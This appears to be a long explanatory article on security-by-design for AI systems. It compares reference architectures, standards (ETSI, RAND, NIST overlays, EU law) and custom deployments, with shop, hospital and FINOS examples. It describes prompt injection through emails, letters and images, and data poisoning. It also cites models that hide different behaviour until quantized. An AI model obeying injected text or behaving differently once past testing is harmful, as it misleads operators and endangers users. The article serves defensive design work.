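# Security by design for AI systems: reference architectures and validated components compared with custom-built deployments

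## What security by design means for an AI system

Security by design means making security decisions part of a system's design and default settings, so that its protection does not depend on additions after release. The idea comes from work on operating systems and other software, and was later applied to artificial intelligence (AI). The more familiar approach is to build a system for its function and then protect it with a firewall, an input filter, and a patch whenever someone finds a flaw.

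Suppose a shop connects a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to answer in text, to its customer mailbox and payment system so that the model can handle complaints and pay refunds. Someone sends an email that tricks the model into refunding an order that never existed. The shop could add a filter for suspicious emails to the finished system, but the attacker could then look for wording that gets past it. Security by design would instead give the model no means of paying. The model would only propose a refund, and a separate program would check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that the refund does not exceed the price before any money is sent. The email might still fool the model, but the check would stop the refund. The filter is still worth having, and both it and the separate program are controls, which are technical or organisational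 measures that reduce a security risk.

Security here means protection against deliberate attack. MeriTalk (2026) noted in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions, and those failures need other remedies.

### Three principles from 1975

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper acknowledges that flaws let users bypass the intended limits even where designers had made security an important objective, and that nobody had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without such flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this was difficult because the requirement is negative. The designer has to prevent *all* unauthorised actions,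 and watching a system work normally does not show that every such action is prevented. They offered eight principles from experience, three of which matter especially for AI.

Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The principle applies directly to agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. An agent that books travel for one employee needs that employee's calendar and a payment card with a limit, for as long as the booking takes. It does not need the company's shared files. Staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the research organisation MITRE published ten tenets for agent identity in October 2026 that follow the same principle.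 Biometric Update reports in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* that, under these tenets, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access usually keeps out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access lets in someone who should stay out, possibly without anyone noticing. The designer of an agent that reads web pages can therefore list the sites it is allowed to visit. A list of forbidden sites would leave open every harmful site the designer had not thought of.

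Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because ordinary users do not try them. Reviewers have to find them by methods such as reading the software line by line, which is practical only for a small design. In the shop's system, the program that checks refunds might be a page of code, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. The language model beside it consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no reviewer can tell what they mean by reading them.

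In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity had "failed to thrive". A system built around a large model is even further from simple, but its designer can still keep the components around the model simple, especially those that decide which actions the model's output can trigger.

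### From Microsoft's process to guidelines for AI

Microsoft made such principles part of its routine in the early 2000s, after computer worms had spread widely through its products. In January 2002, Bill Gates told staff in a memo to choose security over new features where the two conflicted. From 2004, the company made a process called the Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most of its products. During design, teams had to write a threat model, which listed what they wanted to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. They then had to check their code with analysis tools and pass a final security review before release.

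In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in other countries published secure-by-design principles for all software makers. The principles reflect a shift in emphasis from how makers write code to who bears the burden when the code is weak. Their three priorities are that makers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, practise "radical transparency and accountability", and organise their leadership so that security is a top business priority.

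CISA and NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023, applied this allocation of duties to AI. The guidance covers secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Its design guidance begins, before any protective measure, with whether AI is the right way to do the task and what would happen if the AI component behaved unexpectedly or an attacker took control of it. Providers should make the most secure setting the default, and ideally the only option, and ask users to opt in to riskier capabilities. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, CISA and NCSC expect it to tell users further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely, arguing that those users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risk themselves.

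### The lifecycle and what needs protection

The AI lifecycle runs from design through development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Different assets become exposed along the way.

| Stage | Work at this stage | Assets that need protection |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The owner settles the task, the source of the model and the threat model | Design documents, records of known weaknesses |
| Development | A team gathers data, trains or adapts a model and writes its standing instructions | Training data, weights, prompts |
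| Deployment | Engineers install the model and connect it to other systems | Serving software, tools, access keys |
| Maintenance | Operators monitor the system, update it and collect feedback | Logs, user feedback, update channels |
| Retirement | The owner shuts the system down | Remaining copies of weights and logs, keys that still work |

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds; anyone who copies the weights file has the model. Prompts are the texts the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions. Serving software takes in requests, runs the model and returns the answers. Tools are the programs and services the model can call, such as a search engine or the shop's order database. Logs record all this traffic and may contain whatever customers typed, so CISA and NCSC want owners to treat them as sensitive data. Access keys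 and permissions are easy to overlook. According to the National Law Review's summary, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 includes them among the things an organisation should inventory, together with a map of how data flows through the whole system.

Retirement receives less attention than the other lifecycle stages. The 2023 guidelines mention it only as a process that lifecycle plans should include, although the later European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers it.

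Five stages are coarse for security analysis. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed or how people reach it. For example, the paper separates two training steps that other schemes often merge. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example questions and answers, which the people who curate them could corrupt. In alignment, the model learns from human rankings of its answers, which the people doing the ranking could corrupt without being caught by a check on the curators.

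Batzolis and colleagues also point out that feedback from users of the running system often goes back into the training data, so an attacker without access to the developer's computers can still influence the next version. They add that deployment controls alone can seldom repair a compromise from the model stages. That would be a strong reason to decide on security early, but the claim is based on an analysis of earlier literature, not a count of incidents.

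### Why ordinary software security is not enough

An AI system is software, so stolen passwords and unpatched servers endanger it as they do any other software. Three properties of the model create further problems.

In ordinary software, a security flaw usually sits in code that a programmer can find and correct. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, and an attacker can exploit that behaviour even if the code contains no errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes well-known cases in which small alterations to an image led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Fixing such a weakness requires training the model differently or adding controls around it.

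A language model also receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved document as one sequence of text, and nothing in that format prevents a sentence in the document from working as an instruction. Database programmers faced a related problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models lack this separation between instructions and data, and attackers of generative AI often exploit that, according to MeriTalk's report on the 2025 catalogue.

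Finally, nobody can review a model line by line, as economy of mechanism requires. Anyone with the file can view the weights, but they are not written as readable rules. Developers instead test the model on sample inputs, and each test covers only the inputs and the version tested. Batzolis and colleagues cite work on models that appear harmless at full numerical precision but behave differently after quantization, a routine compression that stores each weight with fewer digits. Such a model would pass a test run before compression. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, in support of continuous monitoring and updating.

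According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents found that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not capture prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, since an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

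### Four attacks

NIST issued a draft of the next edition of its catalogue, SP 2400-102e2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the lifecycle stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). It concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). Four attacks recur throughout the subject.

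- In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The corrupted material can also be user feedback that the developer later uses for training.
- In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly, or may plant it in an email, web page or file that the system will read later.
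- In model theft, an attacker copies the weights, or questions the running model often enough to build an imitation of it. The 2025 edition has an entry for this kind of attack under the name "model extraction".
- In model inversion, an attacker works back from a model to the data from which it learned, for instance to details of a patient whose record was in the training set. The nearest entry in the index of the 2025 edition is "reconstruction".

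These attacks differ in how much they can achieve. In the 2025 index, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection against generative AI as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy, and as a means of misuse. They list model extraction only as a breach of privacy. A single injected text can have such varied effects because the result depends on what the model can reach, which the designer decides. In the shop's case, the same email could cost money, expose other customers' addresses or do nothing, depending on what the model is connected to.

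### Standard parts and custom connections

A team can design its own protections or build on existing work. A reference architecture is a reusable design that names the components of a kind of system, their connections and the protections each needs. Vassilev and colleagues include one for companies that adopt large language models. A validated component is a part of a system that someone has tested against a stated requirement, in a stated version and configuration, with a record of the result. The version and configuration matter because a test of last year's version with web access off is not evidence about this year's version with web access on. A custom, or bespoke, deployment is a system that a team designs and assembles for one organisation without a shared design or previously validated parts.

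Attackers as well as builders can read a published design. Saltzer and Schroeder answered this objection in 1975 with the principle of open design. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard and change, rather than on keeping the mechanism secret from attackers. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that some specialists, particularly those used to military security, disagreed because they thought secrecy made an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected.

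The standard and custom routes are the ends of a range. An organisation that trains its own model and writes its own serving software will probably still buy its processors and use common programming libraries. One that buys a finished assistant still decides which employees may use it and which files it can open. CISA and NCSC set out the options in between, which are to train a new model, use an existing one with or without further training, or call a model on someone else's servers. In 2023 the two agencies observed that the simple arrangement of one provider and one user was already becoming uncommon, as providers built other firms' software, data, models and remote services into their own products.

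The shop's system is typical of this middle ground. Its model comes from a large developer and its database from an established supplier, and both may come with test records. The shop's own staff have to write the link between the mailbox, the model and the payment system, because it exists nowhere else. That link crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. In this case, it connects text from strangers to a system that can pay out money. The suppliers' records cover neither the link nor the refund check that guards it, so the shop has to test both itself.

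## What official baselines require at each stage

A security baseline is a minimum set of requirements for every system of a given kind. The same baseline would apply to the shop's refund assistant whether the shop bought a finished product or wrote its own, so baselines give a common measure for comparing standard and custom systems.

The main European baseline for AI is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It builds on the guidelines that CISA and NCSC published in 2023 and on a British government code of practice, as Wired-Gov reported in January 2026.

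### ETSI's thirteen principles

ETSI spreads thirteen principles over five phases and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim it follows the standard, while "should" marks a recommendation. By a count of the text, 49 provisions contain "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

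The provisions assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and the other parties owe them information and protection. One organisation can hold several roles. The shop is the system operator of its refund assistant, the data custodian of its order records, and a developer because its staff adapt a bought-in model into their own system.

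| Phase | Principle | Parties mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | Operators, developers, custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | Operators, developers |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians |
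| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected | None named; most duties fall on operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches | Developers, operators |
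| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators |

Design and development hold 57 of the 72 provisions. Deployment has only five, partly because ETSI puts testing before deployment under development.

In the design phase, developers or operators must document the business need for the system, its security risks and their plans for reducing them. They must give the system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, which makes the 1975 principle of least privilege a formal requirement. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the system does not need. ETSI's example is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the shop's model could read images, an attacker might hide instructions in a photograph attached to a complaint, even though the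 shop meant to process only text.

Developers and operators should build in the means for human oversight, but this is generally a recommendation, not a requirement. If they count on oversight to reduce a risk, however, they shall design, verify and maintain technical measures that support it. A shop that relies on a clerk to approve large refunds would therefore need a working mechanism that holds the payment until the clerk decides.

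During development, all parties that handle assets shall keep an inventory of them and the connections between them. Developers shall separate the environments where they build and adjust models from the rest of their systems. If they take training data from public sources, they shall document how they obtained it, because they may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They should also record the web address and time of collection, so that if they learn that someone poisoned a site during a certain period, they can check whether the bad pages reached the training set.

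At deployment, operators shall tell end-users how the system will use, access and store their data, and explain the system's limitations. Developers and operators should help end-users contain the effects of an attack. At the end of the system's life, developers and operators shall involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

ETSI only recommends some of the steps that make its requirements useful. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs for signs of attack. It requires developers to test a system before release, but only recommends using independent testers and repeating security testing after a major update. An organisation could therefore conform without anyone reading its logs or any independent tester examining its system.

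### When a component comes with poor records

Principle 7 covers the supply chain, meaning the models, data and software that a builder takes from others. Only this principle and Principle 13, on disposal, have a "shall" in every provision. Developers and operators must follow secure supply-chain processes and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Operators must also warn end-users before updating a model.

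ETSI allows an operator to choose a model or component that lacks good documentation or security if the operator can justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier offered the component. Operators and developers must then assess the risk and add controls to mitigate it, and the operator must share the documentation with end-users in an accessible way.

Suppose the shop finds a free model online that sorts complaints by topic, but nobody has recorded what data it was trained on. The shop would first write down why it wants this model instead of a better-documented one. In its risk assessment, it might note that a poisoned model could send certain complaints straight to the refund queue. As a control, the shop could let the model suggest topics but not start refunds. It would also run its own tests on the model and tell its users that the training data is undocumented.

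These conditions make a badly documented component more expensive and embarrassing to use, but they set no threshold for when the documentation is too poor to accept. ETSI does not define "well-documented" or provide a test for an adequate justification, so an assessor can more easily check that the paperwork exists than that the decision was sound.

Under ETSI's baseline, an operator that uses a well-documented component does not have to provide this special justification and disclosure. The operator must still re-run evaluations, as with every released model, and a separate design provision requires a risk assessment for any external component.

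### RAND's fifteen families of controls

RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, offers a baseline organised by control. Its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) combines written guidance with a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. It is not intended to replace compliance frameworks or legal advice.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* groups controls into fifteen families and marks which of four phases each applies to: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven families apply to all four, including access control, data provenance, supply-chain security, logging, testing and incident response. Output monitoring and secure deployment processes start in development, and runtime monitoring starts at deployment. Decommissioning appears in design and operation because RAND has no separate phase for retirement.

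The same family of controls calls for different work in different phases. For access control in the design phase, RAND recommends giving staff only the access to sensitive data that they need. In operation, it recommends restricting the model's interface to authorised users and protecting the keys and credentials that programs use to reach it. ETSI places most of its access rules under development, so a team that treated its phases as a sequence might consider access control finished before the system had any users. RAND guards against that mistake by repeating access control in later phases.

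RAND also ranks the controls within each table by how much risk they could reduce. Its researchers took threats from the lists of two groups, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) and BIML (the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning), linked each control to the threats it mitigates and calculated a weighted sum. The general form of such a score is:

score of a control = sum of the weights of all threats that the control mitigates

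The weights strongly affect the ranking. In the design table for algorithms, RAND ranks regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, above encryption with access control, although it lists three threats that the tests address and five that encryption addresses. To illustrate with invented weights, three threats weighted 3 each would score 9, while five threats weighted 1 each would score 5. RAND's design tables contain no weights or scores, so readers cannot recalculate the ranking for different priorities.

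A sum can also count the same threat more than once. Three of the five threats listed for encryption, "model theft", "model stealing attack" and "model extraction", come from different lists and describe much the same attack. Unless the weights correct for the overlap, a control against that attack gets three times the credit.

Even with perfect weights, the ranking could not show how well a control works, because a link between a control and a threat records only that the control helps against that threat. The ranking also leaves out cost and scores each control separately, although the value of a new control depends on those already in place. Once the shop has its refund check, another measure against fraudulent emails will prevent less loss than it would have before. RAND acknowledges that an organisation's threats and existing controls may change the order, and presents the ranking as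 a starting point.

### One control, from NIST's catalogue to an AI system

ETSI and RAND wrote new lists for AI, while NIST chose to adapt Special Publication 800-53, its existing catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Many organisations already have staff, procedures and auditors for that catalogue. An overlay adapts it to one kind of system or use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

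NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first AI overlay in January 2026. The overlay covers predictive AI, which analyses past data to forecast an outcome or classify a case. One of the outline's two example uses is a system that reads sensor data from machinery, predicts failures and orders maintenance. NIST's treatment of control RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, shows how an overlay works on such a system.

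The catalogue's version of RA-05 requires an organisation to look for weaknesses in its systems but leaves the frequency blank. RA-05 is in NIST's standard selection from the catalogue for moderate-impact systems, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The overlay assumes that an organisation has already implemented this selection, so the factory should have a scanning programme before it starts using the overlay.

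NIST then proposes a value for the blank. The factory would scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on its own risk assessment. Scanning after changes matters most for AI, because the factory updates its model from the repairs its machines turn out to need. A yearly scan of the servers would miss many of these changes.

NIST also adds a discussion of what to scan, listing machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, short-lived computing resources, and the files that make up the model. It marks the control as continuous across the lifecycle and links it to two entries in its catalogue of attacks.

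This adaptation is useful but incomplete, because the factory still has to decide which changes are "significant" and how often to scan between them. NIST advises organisations to consider how to adapt their existing tools to the new components, but it doesn't name a tool or a method. An ordinary scanner looks for software versions with known flaws, so it can miss a poisoned model if the software running it has none.

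Most of the outline makes smaller changes. For AC-06, Least Privilege, NIST keeps the requirement and extends the discussion. It suggests that organisations give training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents separate identities, and restrict each service account to specific data, model files and computers. Ten of NIST's eleven example controls receive only new discussion, and the other, RA-05, has a new value. NIST does not reword any requirement, but it asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

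The project has five planned uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

NIST began with a concept paper in August 2025. In its January 2026 outline, it aimed to publish drafts of a general volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* to *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following a 29 September executive order directing federal agencies to replace the older term. NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

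On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest text and did not list a full draft overlay. An organisation that wants to secure an agent with this method therefore has the general catalogue and the name of a planned overlay, but no published control text for that overlay.

### What is binding

None of these baselines is law in itself. A "shall" in an ETSI standard binds only those who choose to claim conformity or promise it in a contract. The deadline of 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting national standards applied to European standards bodies, not companies. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its entry for the national edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

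US federal agencies must use NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue for their information systems, but it is voluntary for private companies. The AI overlays do not yet add to this requirement, and the outline lets organisations apply its controls "on an as-needed basis". RAND cannot impose requirements.

The main legal duties come from the European Union. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The legal category "high-risk" includes systems that screen job applicants and safety components in certain regulated products.

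These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The postponement of the high-risk rules does not cover that duty.

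The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. These include AI products such as a home camera with a vision model or an assistant that customers install on their computers. The Act usually doesn't cover a service that people use only through a browser, unless the maker of a covered product supplies that service as a necessary part of the product. Makers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings, handle vulnerabilities and draw up a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software inside.

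Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The maker can therefore use much of the same work to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both acts.

| EU duty | Whom it binds | Start |
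|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Makers of covered products | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15, listed uses | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Makers of covered products | 11 December 2027 |
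| AI Act, Article 15, regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

ETSI notes that those it calls "developers" can be "providers" under the AI Act, and that operators can become providers if they change a system. A company that customises a bought-in recruitment tool could therefore take on duties it would not have had as a user. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, and the shop does not sell it as a product, so neither law would impose these particular duties on the shop. For a system of that kind, security expectations come mainly from voluntary baselines and contracts, alongside general rules such as data protection law.

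Companies that do fall under Article 15 still need a detailed text to work from. In the EU, following a standard can give a company a legal presumption that it complies with a law, but only after the European Commission has accepted the standard for that purpose. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing a cybersecurity specification meant for the AI Act. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the 2026 guidelines from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes it as upcoming. Following EN 304 223 may help a company prepare, but it does not give that legal presumption.

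### From requirement to working system

Critics often complain that baselines set goals without explaining how to build a system that meets them. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) found that organisations still struggle to integrate AI successfully, and that useful techniques from researchers get lost in the mass of other work. Its remedy is a reference guide that connects high-level goals with practical methods.

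The complaint fits some of ETSI's provisions better than others. One provision calls for developers to release cryptographic hashes of model components. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an engineer knows what to produce and the recipient knows how to check it. Another provision calls for developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but it doesn't specify what an engineer should do to achieve this.

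The standard's defenders can point to its accompanying guide, TR 104 128, which ETSI published in May 2025. ETSI had promised practical help, with case studies, for small and medium-sized firms and others when it published an earlier version of the requirements that year. The guide covers the requirements provision by provision, with scenarios and example solutions, and includes about four pages on the supply-chain principle. ETSI describes the examples as incomplete, and the guide contains recommendations and options but no requirements. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reported that ETSI planned a further document on generative AI, TR 104 159.

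Ireland's guidelines address the complaint more concretely. They reduce ETSI's thirteen principles to seven, keep the five phases and turn most of the requirements into questions for a public body to ask itself. On suppliers, for example, NCSC-IE asks whether the vendor has provided a bill of materials, a documented patch schedule and independent assurance reports, and whether anyone has reviewed them. It also asks how the organisation would replace an open-source model if its makers withdrew it or an attacker compromised it. The guidelines are advisory. Two worked examples show how much the answers can differ.

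In the first case, a department of about 500 staff buys access to an assistant that runs in a browser. The assistant can read only what staff type or upload, not their mailboxes, calendars or shared files. The department checks the vendor's security certificates and data handling, requires a second login step and records its configuration on a single page. It teaches staff that outside documents may contain hidden text with instructions for the model, and allows them to upload only files they have inspected in full. A small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else gets it. Each month, someone checks that no update has switched off the setting that keeps the department's data out of model training.

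In the second, a department builds a public chatbot around an open-source model to handle several hundred thousand enquiries a year, with an internal version for caseworkers. NCSC-IE describes this system's parts and the boundaries between them. The public-facing part has its own security zone, separate from the internal version, the running model and the data, so that an attacker who takes over the website cannot reach the rest. The public version can draw only on information cleared for release. Neither version may use live case files, and the chatbot never decides whether someone is entitled to a benefit.

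The department that builds its own chatbot also takes on work that the vendor does in the first example. It tests the website, the model's servers, the document store and the development pipeline, hires independent testers to attack the system and configures a way to shut down each version. After launch, it has to follow security notices for the model and every library, and keep a plan for moving to another model. NCSC-IE attributes the difference to how much of the system the department built, how much data it can reach, whether the public can use it and how serious its outputs are. The two examples show which tasks an owner takes on without a vendor, but they don't isolate how much work building adds, because the chatbot is also the more exposed system.

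The guides explain how to place boundaries but give less detail where engineers lack a reliable method. NCSC-IE tells the chatbot's owners to remove any content that could act as a prompt injection from incoming documents, but it does not explain how a program would recognise all such content. No filter can yet do this reliably, and more detailed guidance alone could not fix that. The separate zones and the ban on case files limit the damage when the filtering fails.

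NCSC-IE calls its scenarios worked examples, not templates, and refers readers to ETSI's documents for more technical detail. A department with a different chatbot would have to decide again which zones it needs and what may pass between them. The scenario gives it a starting list of parts, but no reusable design that specifies how they connect.

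## How a reference architecture is made and used

With a reference architecture, several organisations, or several branches of one, can build from the same drawing.

Suppose a group of six hospitals receives thousands of referral letters, in which family doctors ask a specialist to see a patient. The group wants an AI assistant that reads each letter, looks up the patient's record and drafts a reply. The group's central security team writes one reference architecture, and each hospital builds its own copy of the assistant from it.

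### Drawing the system and its boundaries

The team begins by choosing a class of system: assistants that read documents from outside, consult patient records and draft text for a member of staff to approve. An assistant that books appointments by itself falls outside the class because acting without approval needs different controls. "AI in hospitals" would be too wide a class, since a program that reads X-rays has few connections in common with one that answers letters. An architecture for one hospital's referral desk would be too narrow for the other five to reuse.

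The team then draws the data flows, which are the movements of data from one part to another:

1. A family doctor's practice sends a letter to the hospital's intake service, which extracts the text.
2. A clerk checks the name, date of birth and patient number, and confirms which patient the letter concerns.
3. The assistant asks a record gateway, a small conventional program in front of the records database, for that patient's diagnoses, medicines and appointments.
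4. The assistant sends the letter and these extracts through a model gateway to a language model on a supplier's servers, and gets a draft back.
5. A specialist reads the draft beside the original letter, corrects it and approves it.
6. The mail service sends the approved text to the practice's address in the hospital's own directory.
7. Every part writes a record of its work to a log store.

Next, the team marks the trust boundaries. One is the point where a letter arrives from outside. Another, between the assistant and the records database, is easier to miss because the hospital owns both. But the assistant works on text that strangers wrote, so the hospital should trust its requests less than a clerk's.

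At each boundary, the team asks what someone on the less trusted side could send across, and what could leak the other way. It can start from a published method such as MAESTRO, which examines an agent system layer by layer and then looks at how the layers interact (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a ten-layer agent architecture to go with it, from infrastructure up to governance. Working through layers can reveal threats that a search of the boundaries misses. For example, if the model's maker trained it on poisoned data, the drafts could be wrong even though every letter and every request looks normal.

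The team assigns each control to a component that will enforce it, so the control must be specific. One group of programmers can build and test "The record gateway refuses every record except the confirmed patient's", whereas "Patient data stays confidential" is too vague to assign to anyone. The team also records the test or other evidence that would show that the control works.

| Boundary | Threat | Control | Component | Evidence |
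|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside practice to hospital | A letter carries a harmful program or hidden instructions | Accept listed file types from registered practices only; convert them to plain text | Intake service | Results from a set of harmful test files, run at each release |
| Assistant to patient records | The assistant reads other patients' records | Give read-only access to the confirmed patient's record, ending when the case closes | Record gateway | Automated test that requests a second patient's record and expects a refusal |
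| Hospital to model supplier | Patient data reaches the wrong party, or the supplier keeps it | Send listed fields only, to one approved address; forbid storage by contract | Model gateway | Sample of outgoing requests, copy of the firewall rules, signed contract |
| Draft to outside practice | A false reply goes out, or a reply goes to the wrong address | Require a specialist's approval of the exact text; take the address from the directory | Mail service | Test that an unapproved or altered draft stays inside; approval record for each letter |
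| Running system to support staff | Staff or an intruder read patient data in the logs | Limit access to named staff; encrypt the logs; delete them after 90 days | Log store | Test with an unauthorised account; monthly list of who opened the logs |

The evidence varies in strength. The refusal test checks the record gateway directly. A signed contract shows only that the supplier promised not to keep the data, and the hospital can't easily verify that the promise was kept. An approval record proves that a specialist pressed a button, but not that she read the draft. The team could check whether specialists read the drafts by occasionally inserting one with a known error and counting how many specialists catch it.

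Converting a letter to plain text removes a hidden program but keeps all the wording, including any instructions meant for the model. The controls on records and outgoing mail must therefore work even when a letter has misled the model.

Finally, the team states what a hospital may change. Each hospital can pick its own records software, use another model supplier that accepts the same terms, or keep logs for less than 90 days. No hospital may let the assistant alter records or send a letter without approval. Any new connection needs a new threat review before it goes live. The team gives the reason beside each fixed rule so that a hospital can judge whether a different arrangement would serve the same purpose.

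### The FINOS library for financial firms

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), which has more than 100 members, including banks and technology companies, is building a library of such architectures for finance. *Governance as Code*, the project's page, describes the library as a set of reference architectures and threat models, including patterns for systems with several agents and for agents that use tools. The threat models draw on FINOS's AI Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them.

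Banks and other users could shape the work early. FINOS (2025) invited leaders in security, architecture and model risk, and people who had seen AI systems in use, to an event in New York. One goal was a common, reusable architecture for agents in financial institutions.

FINOS's *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture* is a detailed example, with layers for user interaction, the agent gateway, the agent runtime, knowledge, language models, tool connections, evaluation and observability. Gateways inspect traffic to agents, models and tools. The knowledge layer holds the documents that agents search, and the observability layer collects logs and measurements from all the other layers. The tool connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking models to outside programs and data.

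FINOS lists 25 capabilities of this system, 32 threats and 23 controls. It links each threat to a capability and to at least one control, and attaches two assessment requirements to each control. A firm can follow one threat through the catalogue much like a row of the hospital's table. For example, a model supplier may retrain its model or change a default setting without telling customers, so that a firm's earlier tests no longer describe the model in use. The corresponding control is to record and fix the exact model version in the model registry, the component that tracks which models the firm uses. The firm can then see when the supplier makes a change, and can check whether it meets the control's two assessment requirements.

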